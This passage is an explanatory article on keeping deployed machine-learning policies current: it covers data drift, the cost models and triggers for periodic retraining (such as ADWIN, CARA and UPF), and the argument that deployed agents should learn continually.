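# Fixed, Periodically Retrained and Continually Learning Policies: How Deployed Systems Decay and How They Are Kept Current

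## What it means to fix a policy, retrain it, or let it keep learning

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it observes. Engineers usually produce a policy by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a mathematical model until its choices score well on past data or in a simulator. Once the model is deployed, or put to use in the setting it was built for, engineers can keep the policy fixed, periodically replace it with a newly trained one, or let it keep learning during use. The choice matters because conditions change, and a policy that suited the conditions it was trained for may perform badly in new ones.

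A policy is whatever turns facts about a situation into an action. For example, a program might choose the story for the one large headline on a news site's home page. Whenever a reader opens the page, the program receives a few facts (the hour, the device, the section the reader visited last and the stories available) and chooses a story. Choosing the story is the action. The reward is a score for how well the action turned out, in this case 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The policy is often a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so that the chosen stories get more clicks.

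Learning from reward in this way is called reinforcement learning. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the loop similarly: an agent (the learning program) observes an input, produces an action and receives a single number for how good the action was. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, but the number can come late. If dull headlines in March lead a subscriber to cancel in June, the agent has to work out how much each of hundreds of earlier picks contributed.

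### Drift

Suppose the site trains its headline picker on three months of clicks in spring and then leaves the weights alone. By autumn the picker earns fewer clicks. One possible cause is covariate shift, a change in the inputs. For example, the site may have launched a phone app, so that most visits now come from commuters at seven in the morning instead of office computers at noon. Each kind of reader still clicks on the same kinds of stories, but the mix of readers has changed. Another possible cause is concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same inputs. The same people may visit at the same hours but no longer open stories about opinion polls because the election is over.

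X is what the program observes, and Y is the outcome it has to predict, here the click. Covariate shift changes P(X), how often each input occurs, but not P(Y | X), the chance of each outcome given the input. Concept drift changes P(Y | X). Many authors call the first "virtual" drift and the second "real" drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses those names and adds "mixed" drift for cases where both happen together. Its example of mixed drift is credit-card fraud, with customers' holiday spending as the real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as the virtual drift. Although the definitions are exact, applying them to a live system is often guesswork, and one could argue for swapping the labels in this example because holiday spending changes what ordinary purchases look like, while new tactics change which purchases deserve suspicion.

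The distinction still matters in practice because the two kinds of change call for different repairs. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested this on artificial data streams of 20,000 examples with a change at the halfway point, running each ten times. In one stream, the rule linking inputs to answers changed, and a model left alone averaged 0.604 accuracy, compared with 0.862 for one retrained after an alarm. In another, only a threshold in the rule moved, and retraining raised accuracy from 0.867 to 0.917. When only the inputs changed, retraining barely raised accuracy, from 0.894 to 0.896, and required 2,000 newly labelled examples.

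Covariate shift can be harmful, although in Oda's stream the old model remained correct on the new inputs, so retraining had almost nothing to repair. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes a shift towards inputs that were sparse in the earlier data from an "expansionary" shift towards inputs that were absent from it. In an expansionary shift, a model has to extrapolate, and it can be badly wrong even though the rule linking inputs to right answers has not changed. Cases where only the inputs or only the right answers change also seem atypical. In INSECTS, a benchmark stream with five documented change points, Oda found that both changed at every point.

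Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the usual terms: abrupt (everything changes in one step), gradual (old and new patterns coexist for a while), incremental (a slight change at every step) and recurrent (an old pattern returns). For the news site, a sudden war would cause abrupt drift, an ageing readership incremental drift and the football season recurrent drift. Recurrent drift makes it risky to throw away old data, because last August's clicks may describe this August better than July's do.

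### Where the changes come from

Covariate shift and concept drift describe what changed. In *Position*, a paper from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) identify four causes of change once a policy is in use.

One source of change is the agent's own actions. A policy that keeps showing celebrity stories may lead readers to like them more, or drive away readers who dislike them. Either way, its past choices affect the audience whose clicks it receives later. To capture this, Behdin and colleagues model the environment as a function of the whole history of actions and observations. Each action lengthens that history, so the agent can never return to an earlier history.

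The environment's dynamics (how it responds to what the agent does) can also change regardless of the agent's actions. Seasons change, hardware ages, markets move, and governments pass regulations. Some of these changes follow a cycle, and others come without warning.

Goals change as well. If the publisher decides in September that subscriptions matter more than clicks, the best headline changes even though the readers and stories are the same as in August. People make this kind of change deliberately, so they know when it will happen and can plan retraining around it, whereas the other sources of change come without notice.

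The last is what Behdin and colleagues call emergent novelty: situations that never came up in training, such as the first week of a pandemic on a news site. They single out "black swans", rare and very costly events that an agent may treat as impossible. Novelty differs from the rest of the list because the world need not have changed. Any training run is finite and omits some situations, and a long enough deployment will encounter some of them. Behdin and colleagues call this inevitable, based on the Big World Hypothesis, the idea that the world is always more complex than any agent inside it can represent.

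### Train, then fix

In the oldest approach, train-then-fix, engineers train a policy before deployment and run it without further learning until they replace it. Several of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning used this approach, and it was a sensible choice for each of them.

TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, learned by playing against itself; one early network played 200,000 games. The computer could simulate the game completely, so it could generate experience with little effort, and the rules of backgammon do not change between training and the match. The program got stronger between public appearances because new versions replaced old ones, although the old ones had not decayed. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991, and version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie.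 Tesauro warned that the same approach might not carry over to financial trading, where one might have only a fixed amount of historical data and no way to simulate more.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had to play well for a week, from 9 to 15 March 2016, when it played Lee Sedol five times and won four games. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) calls Lee the best player of the previous decade. After the one defeat, Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, said that the team would work out the program's mistakes once they were in London (British Go Association, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, 2016). A member of the team told the University of Toronto that they would spend the next few weeks going through the games to see how to improve the program. People therefore had to do the learning from that loss, after the match. The version that later beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie had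 trained on its predecessors' self-play games, as Okun reported from the match in Wuzhen.

The third case is a fixed policy in an environment that changes constantly. Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons through the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon can only go up or down, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows the right way, and the wind never stops changing. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a controller that learned on the ground, from tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In the air it only ran the finished network, minute by minute, which took little computation. Over 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours above the Pacific, it kept balloons near their target more often than Loon's hand-built controller and used less power.

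A frozen policy could cope with shifting winds because only its mapping from observations to actions was fixed, and its actions could still change from minute to minute. The controller's inputs included estimates of the wind, so a new wind was just a new input, of a kind the simulator had already produced in great variety. A change in the world hurts a fixed policy when it does not show in the policy's observations or when it lies beyond anything in training.

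Behdin and colleagues attribute the successes of train-then-fix to the settings, which were unchanging, easy to simulate accurately, or so brief and local that serious drift had no time to build up. That seems right, so these successes are weak evidence of how a frozen policy would perform over several years in a market or on a news site.

### Three choices that get run together

Whether a system is fixed or continually learning depends on at least three separate choices, though people often talk as if it were only one.

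The three approaches differ most obviously in how often the policy changes, from never to after every action. When updates are far apart, performance has time to decline before the next one raises it again, so a plot of performance over time has a sawtooth shape.

Engineers also choose where an update starts. They can train from random weights on whatever data they have kept, or continue from the current weights. Starting from random weights discards everything the old network learned, so the new one has to learn it again. Tesauro considered it a nuisance that enlarging TD-Gammon's network meant restarting this way. Continuing from the current weights takes less computation, but neural networks develop other problems when they train for very long.

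Who or what triggers an update also matters. A manager may order a new model after noticing falling click rates, a schedule may start retraining at two in the morning, or the system may respond to its own measurements. Oda's monitor does the last of these. It compares recent data with older data and starts retraining on the recent window when the right answers appear to have changed. These automatic updates are rare and irregular.

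Three versions of the headline picker show how the choices combine.

| Version | How often | Starting point | What sets off an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rebuild | Once a year | Random weights, newly gathered data | A person |
| Nightly automatic retrain | Once a day | Random or present weights, as the engineers prefer | A clock that people set once |
| Step-by-step learner | After every action and its reward | Present weights | The learning rule itself |

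A step-by-step learner makes many tiny corrections. TD-Gammon, while it trained, was one. After each move it compared its new estimate of the game's outcome with the estimate from one move earlier, and changed the weights by

α × (new estimate − previous estimate) × (a sum over the gradients of its estimates so far),

where α is a small constant, the step size. The gradients show how much each weight contributed to an estimate, and the sum counts recent estimates more heavily than old ones. For a match, the learning was off. So the same rule can give a train-then-fix system or one that never stops learning, depending on whether anybody turns it off. Behdin and colleagues make the point with a toy network of 64 weights. If the step size shrinks to zero, the network settles on one policy for good; if it never reaches zero, the search goes on.

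A continual learner is an agent that keeps updating its policy for as long as it is in use, without waiting for a person to start each update. Nightly retraining is a borderline case because it needs nobody's permission but runs on a schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can be continual learning when it is part of the agent's own operation and the agent triggers it. They object that in practice it usually belongs to an outside pipeline, where human judgement limits when and how the policy changes.

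Treating the three choices separately helps prevent a common misreading of the evidence. If a picker that updates every night beats one that engineers rebuild every year, the result supports frequent updates. It doesn't show whether the system should decide on those updates itself, or whether training should start from the old weights.

### When learning can stop

Some systems need neither retraining nor continual learning. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) announced a computer proof that checkers, a game with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, ends in a draw if neither side errs. The proof contains an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour. Behdin and colleagues treat this as the model case of a policy that can stay fixed, since further learning "will not improve its win rate".

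That is a little too strong, because the game is only "weakly" solved. The proof guarantees at least a draw from the opening position, but it need not include a way to win after an opponent blunders. If the reward is for not losing, there is nothing left to learn, but there might be if the reward is for beating weak players as often as possible. A policy is optimal only with respect to a particular reward, meaning that no other policy would earn more of it.

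Most deployed systems are far from that point. The best policy may be too complicated for the network to represent, or finding it may take more time, data or computing power than is available. Behdin and colleagues use the term "measurable deployment" for cases where this is true and the agent still receives a reward signal after deployment, and they argue that agents in this setting should never stop learning. The headline picker qualifies because it will never be perfect and it continues to receive clicks. So do ride-hailing platforms, which can count completed rides, and coding assistants, whose users accept or reject each suggestion. A robot vacuum cleaner in a private home mostly does not, because feedback there is sporadic, unlike in an instrumented factory.

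Detecting a changed rule depends on feedback. When Oda delayed the correct answers by 1,000 examples, his monitor took 2,300 examples to detect a changed rule, up from 1,300; with a delay of 2,000, it took 3,300. The delay did not slow its detection of changed inputs, which requires no answers. A news site without click data could therefore detect a change in its audience, but hardly a change in that audience's taste. Behdin and colleagues add that the feedback must be trustworthy. Clicks are a doubtful case because misleading headlines earn them too.

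## Why periodic retraining gives a sawtooth, and how to choose the interval

A news site with a steady supply of clicks can use a short calculation to choose how often to retrain its headline picker, and the same calculation explains the shape of the sawtooth. It gives a better answer than habit, which many teams rely on. Evidently AI's *Is it time to retrain your machine learning model?* describes teams that retrain overnight because it is convenient, teams that picked once a month because it seemed about right, and teams that wait for users to complain.

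### A simple model of the sawtooth

The calculation is a simplified illustration, not a result from the research on retraining, although stock managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder goods. Suppose a freshly trained picker performs as well as the best picker the site could have at that moment, and its daily loss relative to the best available picker then grows by d each day. After t days, it loses d × t a day. The site retrains every T days, and each retraining costs c, which covers staff time, computing, testing and the risk that the new version is faulty.

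Performance then falls in a straight line for T days and jumps back up. The loss over one cycle is the area of a triangle with base T and height dT, or dT²/2. Adding c and dividing by the length of the cycle gives

average daily cost = dT/2 + c/T.

A longer interval raises the cost of staleness, dT/2, and lowers the cost of retraining, c/T. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

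T* = √(2c/d), where the cost is √(2cd) a day.

If the site's daily loss grows by $100 each day after training and each retraining costs $20,000 (d = 0.1 and c = 20, in thousands of dollars), the best interval is √400 = 20 days. The average cost is then $2,000 a day, half from stale headlines and half from retraining. If automation makes retraining a hundred times cheaper, at $200 (c = 0.2), the best interval and the average daily cost both fall by a factor of ten, to 2 days and $200.

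Moderate errors in the interval add relatively little cost. At c = 20, retraining every 10 days or every 40 days costs $2,500 a day, only a quarter more than the best schedule. If the site misjudges c by a factor of two, its interval is off by a factor of about 1.4, and it pays 6% more than it would on the best schedule.

Rough estimates of c and d are therefore good enough for a first schedule. To estimate d, engineers can train a model on old data and score it on each later month. For c, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests adding up engineering hours, computing and the risk of a bad release. In its example, retraining costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. This calculation assumes that the daily loss is constant. If the daily loss instead rose steadily from zero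 to $500 over ten days, d would be $50, and the square-root formula would give an interval of 6.3 days.

Energy belongs in c as well. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) estimated a year's energy use for models that predict equipment failures and found that it differed greatly between monthly and weekly retraining.

### Delay between the data and the release

A new model is already somewhat out of date on its first day, because collecting data, training, testing and release take time. If the newest training data are five days old at release, the picker starts with a loss of 5d a day instead of zero. Every tooth of the saw starts below the top, and the average cost becomes

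d × delay + dT/2 + c/T.

The delay adds the same daily cost at any interval, so it does not change which interval is best. With d = 0.1, five days of delay add $500 a day. That raises the total from $2,000 to $2,500 a day when a retraining costs $20,000, and from $200 to $700 a day when it costs $200. A team that has already made retraining cheap therefore gains more from releasing faster than from retraining more often.

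Slow feedback has the same effect. A click arrives within seconds, but a lender may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays. If outcomes arrive 30 days late, even a model released today was trained on month-old data. At d = 0.1, that delay costs $3,000 a day.

### Drift that does not follow a straight line

Under sudden drift, the daily loss stays flat and then jumps. Suppose it jumps by $10,000 at unpredictable times, once every 100 days on average. A site that retrains on a calendar has the same average loss as before, because each day brings a 1% chance of a $10,000 jump, which is an expected increase of $100. Its best interval is still 20 days, and it still pays $2,000 a day. If the site could detect each jump immediately and repair it with a single retraining, it would pay an average of $20,000 every 100 days, or $200 a day.

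That tenfold saving is the reason to watch for drift instead of retraining on a fixed schedule, but slow detection and false alarms can erase it. Each day the site takes to notice a jump adds $100 to the average daily cost, so a lag of 18 days cancels the whole saving. Nine false alarms for every real jump would also cancel it.

When drift accelerates, retraining too late raises the average cost more than retraining too early. If the daily loss grows with the square of the model's age, retraining at twice the best interval raises the average cost by 67%, while retraining at half that interval raises it by 42%. With steady drift, either mistake raises it by 25%.

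Under seasonal drift, performance can rise again before the next retraining, because a picker trained on last summer's clicks may do badly in January and recover by July.

### How models age in practice

The broadest survey of model ageing is a few years old and covers small models. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired each of 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices with four common kinds of model, from a linear regression to a small neural network. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 pairs. In each simulation, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a random number of days later, and divided the test error by the model's error at the time of training.

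They found that model quality declined with age in 91% of the pairs, even though they had excluded datasets in which the quantity being predicted changed abruptly. They don't say how large a rise in error counted as decline, so the figure shows that ageing is common but not how often the decline is large enough to justify retraining.

The individual curves are more informative because many are far from straight. On one weather dataset, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model trained on the same data barely changed in several years. For some models, the typical error hardly moved but the spread widened, so the worst predictions got much worse, which an average of past errors would hide. Other errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, including errors in predicting flight delays less than an hour ahead, where the raw data showed no obvious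 seasons. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, the seasonal swings in its error became stronger and their peaks higher. A longer history covers more of the cycle but also includes more outdated examples.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift, and that drift can trigger ageing but does not fully explain it. They are right that the amount of drift in the data is a poor guide to the damage, because two models can react very differently to the same change. But if neither the inputs nor the rule linking them to the answers changed, a frozen model would not get worse with age. Datasets without abrupt jumps can still contain slow changes in that rule.

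### Calendar, drift detector or performance threshold

Besides a fixed schedule, two automatic triggers are common. A performance threshold starts retraining when the recent error rate passes a set level, and a drift detector starts it when it finds evidence of change. The best-known detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent data, often the model's errors, and signals drift when the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.

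In the simple model, the best performance threshold for retraining is a daily loss of dT* = √(2cd), which is $2,000 in the example with c = $20,000. An equivalent rule is to add up the losses since the last training and retrain when the total reaches c, which in the example happens on day 20. Waiting until a single day's loss equals the cost of retraining would take 200 days and cost $10,100 a day on average.

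*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the three triggers in a simulation. Each artificial stream had 10,000 examples, and the right answers began to change halfway through. Each trigger could retrain the model, a linear classifier, at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the model stayed frozen between retrainings. The table shows its average accuracy after the change began.

| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
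|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

Retraining on a fixed schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, where the right answers switched back and forth every 1,000 examples, it came last of the three methods, but the gap was too small to be statistically reliable. It also had the best overall average on two real datasets, one of network intrusions and one of loan defaults.

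False alarms explain much of the threshold's poor performance. When new models took effect almost immediately, they used up the entire retraining allowance before the drift began. With a long delay before each release, the threshold's accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 0.493 to 0.717, because the simulation allowed only one retraining at a time and the delay left part of the allowance for after the drift began.

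A better threshold might have changed the ranking. The model's normal error rate was 23.8%, and Dasari set the alarm at 27% over the latest 200 predictions. The error rate over 200 predictions has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from chance alone, so roughly one window in seven would set off the alarm without any drift. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thresholds are easy to set badly, but weaker evidence that scheduled retraining beats a well-chosen threshold.

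ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift, because slowly rising errors differ little between the older and newer parts of the window.

Long release times can also disrupt a calendar. In the simulation, a retraining could take 520 steps from start to release, while the most frequent calendar scheduled one every 500 steps. Every other retraining was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 planned retrainings took place. Training and release together have to take less time than the interval.

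Even a correct detection of drift may not call for retraining. Dasari also examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 input features had clearly shifted between the first half and the second, but the shift did not consistently make the fraud model worse. Similarly, in Oda's artificial stream, retraining after a change in the inputs alone gained almost nothing. When ADWIN monitored the model's errors instead of its inputs on Dasari's transactions, it used up its whole allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, and Dasari attributes the erratic stream of errors to this imbalance.

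Error rates can also rise because the task has become harder for every model. If readers start clicking more or less at random, the headline picker's error goes up, and a newly trained picker would do no better. It is more useful to know the gap between the old model's error and its replacement's, but nobody can measure that without training the replacement. For such cases, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds two options to retraining or doing nothing. The system can alert a person or return to an earlier version of the model.

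Late labels (the right answers for past predictions) delay any retraining trigger that relies on errors, as they delayed Oda's monitor. Dasari assumed that each label arrived straight after its prediction, which is realistic for clicks but not for loans. Retraining dates can be set on a fixed schedule without labels, although the training itself still requires them.

A trigger based on performance may look effective merely because it retrains more often, so the case for watching performance is stronger when a study separates the timing of updates from their number. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares its trigger with the same number of updates spread evenly over the stream, and reports that frequency alone does not explain the accuracy. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) includes a similar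 control for a system that decides at each step whether to fine-tune the model or wait.

A trigger can also save money by intervening less often. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), yearly retraining from 2010 to 2018 gave an average AUC of 0.661. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A drift trigger gave 0.641 with one retraining and two recalibrations, which adjust a model's predicted probabilities without retraining it. On the study's cost scale, yearly retraining cost 45 and the trigger cost 12. But that scale counts only the interventions, so it cannot show whether the saving was worth the 0.02 loss in AUC.

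### Putting the price of retraining into the decision

A drift detector uses the same rule whether a retraining costs $200 or $20,000. Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, questioned the usual assumption that a model should be updated as soon as possible. They treated an update as an investment, worthwhile only if the gain in performance exceeds the resources it uses. Their framework lets a team judge whether past updates were worthwhile, but it does not include a procedure for deciding on the next one.

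Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, built such a procedure, called CARA. It starts from the cases that users actually ask about. For example, an estate agent whose customers buy only mansions loses little from a model that is wrong about studio flats. CARA therefore scores the old model on new examples with known answers and gives more weight to examples that resemble current queries. For a query q, the estimated loss is

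ψ(q) = average over new examples (x, y) of [similarity of q and x] × [the model's loss on (x, y)].

CARA calculates the staleness cost by summing this over all current queries and subtracting the same sum over the model's training data.

An administrator sets the retraining cost in the same units. If training takes five seconds and the retraining cost is 150 misclassified queries, each second of computing counts as much as 30 misclassified queries. One version of CARA retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated staleness cost does, and a third at fixed intervals. For each version, a program uses recorded data to find the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest total cost.

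Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the threshold version of CARA cost 8% more than the best schedule chosen in hindsight on electricity prices, 6% more on flight delays and 26% more on forest types. ADWIN cost 286%, 86% and 74% more. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also claim that CARA is more accurate than the drift detectors, and they did observe this when retraining costs were low. Averaged over all retraining costs, however, ADWIN was more accurate on all three datasets. On electricity, for instance, its accuracy was 0.72 against 0.68, with 20 retrainings against 2.4. CARA's advantage is that it avoids retraining when the cost exceeds the benefit.

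The experiments also tested the mistaken rule of waiting to retrain until the current loss equals the cost of retraining. This untuned rule did almost as well as CARA on the real data. On an artificial dataset with slow, steady drift, it cost 185% more than the best schedule, compared with 46% more for CARA's tuned threshold.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, define the problem more directly. Time is divided into T periods, with N predictions in each. A wrong prediction costs e and a retraining costs c. The total cost of a schedule is

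eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods), where α = c/(eN).

The ratio α expresses the cost of retraining as an amount of error. If a retraining costs $10,000, a mistake costs $5 and the model makes 10,000 predictions a week, then α = 10,000/50,000 = 0.2. The retraining pays for itself if the weekly reductions in error rate add up to more than 0.2, for example if the error rate is more than 2.5 percentage points lower in each of eight weeks.

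Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on the same test data, between a model and one trained a single period later. They state that the best number of retrainings, r*, satisfies

r* ≤ T − √(α/L).

The number of worthwhile retrainings is limited because one more retraining adds a limited amount of newer data, each period of newer data lowers the error rate by at most L, and only a limited number of periods remain to benefit. With T = 8, L = 0.02 and α = 0.5, the limit is 8 − √25 = 3 retrainings. With α = 1, it is 0.93, which is less than one, so the team should not retrain at all.

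The limit is loose. With eight periods, a model retrained in period 4 uses data four periods newer than the original model's and serves for five periods, so retraining then can save at most 4 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.4. No other timing can save more, so the best number of retrainings is already zero at α = 0.5. On one of their artificial datasets, Regol and colleagues found that the best schedule in hindsight had no retrainings once α passed about 0.5, while their formula guaranteed this only above 0.96.

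The formula also fails slightly at the other extreme, when there is only one period. If α is half of L, a retraining can save twice its cost, but the formula gives a limit of 0.29, which rules that retraining out. Replacing T with T + 1 fixes this.

### Forecasting whether a retraining will pay

The limit can only rule out retrainings. To choose when to retrain, Regol and colleagues developed the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF). It fits a linear regression to the error rates of past models on later data, typically from seven periods. The regression predicts a model's error rate from when the model was trained, when it is tested, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs have recently moved. It can also forecast the error rate of a model that has not been trained yet.

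At each period, UPF compares the total future cost of retraining now with that of keeping the current model, including the later retrainings that each choice would lead to. Because the forecasts are uncertain, each total is a range of possible costs. UPF picks the option with the lower 95th percentile, the level that the cost should exceed only one time in twenty. It then adds the newly observed error rates to its records and refits the regression.

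Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real datasets and two artificial ones. The real datasets covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews of hotels and restaurants, video game reviews, and wildlife photographs. In one artificial dataset the inputs changed over time, and in the other the rule changed. Each test ran for eight periods, and the main score was the total cost across a range of values of α.

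UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven, although according to the abstract it consistently outperforms existing methods on all of them. On flight delays, CARA had a slightly lower cost (2.275 against 2.287). Some of UPF's wins were just as narrow, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on the reviews. Its largest gain was on the wildlife photographs, where its cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the next best method and 2.50 for the best schedule in hindsight.

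On the electricity data, when the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9), UPF retrained 0.1 times on average and came within 0.01 of the lowest possible total cost. ADWIN retrained about once, and its total cost was over 20% higher. When the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1), UPF retrained 2.5 times and again had the lowest total cost of the methods tested, but the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy, compared with 75% for UPF. On the video-game critiques, when the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained roughly the right number of times but at the wrong moments, so methods that retrained more often did better.

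UPF's main advantage over CARA is that it forecasts the replacement's error as well as the old model's. CARA compares the old model's performance on new and old data, so a task that has become harder for every model can look like staleness in the old one. CARA also sets its thresholds once, while UPF keeps learning from new results. However, Regol and colleagues tested UPF against a modified CARA, which they adapted to their own objective by leaving out the subtraction of the loss on the old data.

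Both methods need a value for α, which few companies know precisely. On the video-game dataset, UPF's cost rose by more than 1% only when the estimate was far off. This is consistent with the simple sawtooth model, whose cost curve is so flat that doubling or halving the price estimate barely changes the cost.

### When an update costs almost nothing

In the simple model, the best interval shrinks towards zero as retraining gets cheaper, and the teeth become too small to see. Dasari tested something close to this by repeating the simulations with a model that also adjusted its weights slightly after every labelled example. With these small updates, changing the schedule of full retrainings, or dropping them altogether, made no difference large enough to matter in practice in any of 54 comparisons.

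After the drift, a model that learned from each example and was never fully retrained had an accuracy of 0.774 on the artificial data, 0.960 on network intrusions and 0.715 on loans. A model that was retrained on a fixed schedule and frozen in between had accuracies of 0.658, 0.844 and 0.704. On the loans, adding full retrainings to the per-example updates lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.715 to 0.702, because each new model started from a small sample of recent data and what the old one had learned was lost.

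These were linear models with instant feedback, and larger neural networks may behave differently when they train for a long time. The frozen model was also retrained at most 20 times, while the other could learn from each of thousands of examples, so much of the gap may come from how often the model changed.

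## The rusting pendulum and the argument that deployed agents should never stop learning

In Dasari's simulation, a linear model that made a small adjustment after every example did not need full retraining. Behdin and colleagues claim much more generally that an agent in any measurable deployment should never stop learning. They argue mostly from what the best possible agent would do, and support this with a small experiment on a simulated pendulum whose hinge gradually rusts.

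### From a large world to endless learning

The argument starts from the fact that an agent has a finite number of weights and limited time, data and computing power for setting them. If those resources are enough to find an optimal policy, as they were for checkers, the agent can find it and stop learning. But Behdin and colleagues think that most deployed agents, whatever policy they settle on, will later meet situations that another policy would have handled better, because the world is too varied for any policy within their reach and keeps changing.

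Many of these agents also keep receiving a reward signal, such as clicks. An agent that learns from this signal can correct some of its mistakes, whereas a frozen one repeats them until somebody replaces it. Behdin and colleagues conclude that the best agent never settles on a policy and that engineers who freeze a policy give up performance.

This step depends on a trustworthy signal, and Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor could corrupt what an agent learns. A frozen policy may also act badly on a faulty reading, but its weights will be unchanged when somebody replaces the sensor.

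The claim about the agent's limits relies on the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in a 2024 paper. Javed had already presented it in a talk at Amii, where Behdin and colleagues work. According to the summary in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent could not represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data. Javed concluded that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are a promising way to deal with such problems.

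*The World Is Bigger* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which a bigger network does not solve the problem. The agent is part of its environment, and this constrains it regardless of its capacity. Earlier researchers had imposed a limit on the agent by hand, which Lewandowski and colleagues consider somewhat arbitrary.

Javed's phrase "for many problems" leaves room for exceptions, so engineers still have to ask whether their own deployment is one. Behdin and colleagues expect few exceptions. They point out that even a robot arm that repeats the same movement all day loses accuracy as its joints wear.

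Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual textbook model of the environment, the Markov decision process, suits continual learning badly. In this model, the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken, according to rules that stay the same. Learning is then a search for an optimal policy, so it seems natural to stop once the agent has found one. Bowling and Elelimy also object to three habits that go with the model: concentrating on optimal policies, scoring agents by their expected total reward, and testing them in episodes that start afresh each time.

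This is why Behdin and colleagues use their history-based model instead, but they admit that it has a drawback. The standard proofs that common algorithms settle on good answers assume a Markov process, and without that assumption they no longer apply. Even if the best possible agent would never stop learning, an existing algorithm that never stops may still perform poorly.

### What it means never to stop

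The argument needs a definition of "never stop learning", and Behdin and colleagues take theirs from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. For Abel and colleagues, a problem calls for continual learning if "the best agents never stop learning". They make this precise by treating learning as a search through a set of policies, which they call the basis. If the policy is a neural network, each possible setting of its weights is one member of the basis. A learning rule σ then chooses a member for every history h:

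σ(h) = the policy to use after history h.

After each new observation, the rule may keep the current policy or switch to another. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, is a learning rule because it moves from one setting of the weights to the next in response to data. An agent has stopped learning if, from some moment on, it always behaves like a single member of the basis. An agent that never stops learning in any possible history is a continual learner. The problem is continual if every optimal agent is a continual learner, where "optimal" means scoring highest among the agents the designers are considering.

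Under this definition, Behdin and colleagues move too quickly when they write that the best agent cannot end its search because no reachable policy is optimal. Abel and colleagues prove that no member of the basis is optimal in a continual problem, but it does not follow that a problem is continual whenever no member of the basis is optimal. Suppose that one of two buttons pays a dollar at every press, the other pays nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Neither "always press left" nor "always press right" is optimal at the start, but the best agent still stops learning. It tries one button, learns from the result which one pays, and presses that one forever.

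The argument needs the stronger premise that no policy ever becomes the best one for all the remaining time. Lasting drift can make this premise true, but limited capacity alone does not.

The definition also depends on which policies count as the basis. Suppose a headline picker has frozen weights but keeps a running count of each topic's clicks over the past week and favours popular topics. If the basis contains rules that depend only on the current reader, the picker keeps switching between rules, so it is learning. If the basis also includes rules that use the running count, the same picker, showing the same headlines, is following one fixed rule and so is not learning.

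Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, any continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of basis. They argue that the choice is rarely arbitrary in practice, because engineers can build and run only certain networks, and the weights of the chosen network are the obvious basis. That is a reasonable way to classify a particular system, but it also means that engineers could get many of the benefits of continual learning from fixed weights and a good memory, much as Loon's frozen balloon controller coped with changing winds by taking wind estimates as inputs.

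### Ten worlds that switch without warning

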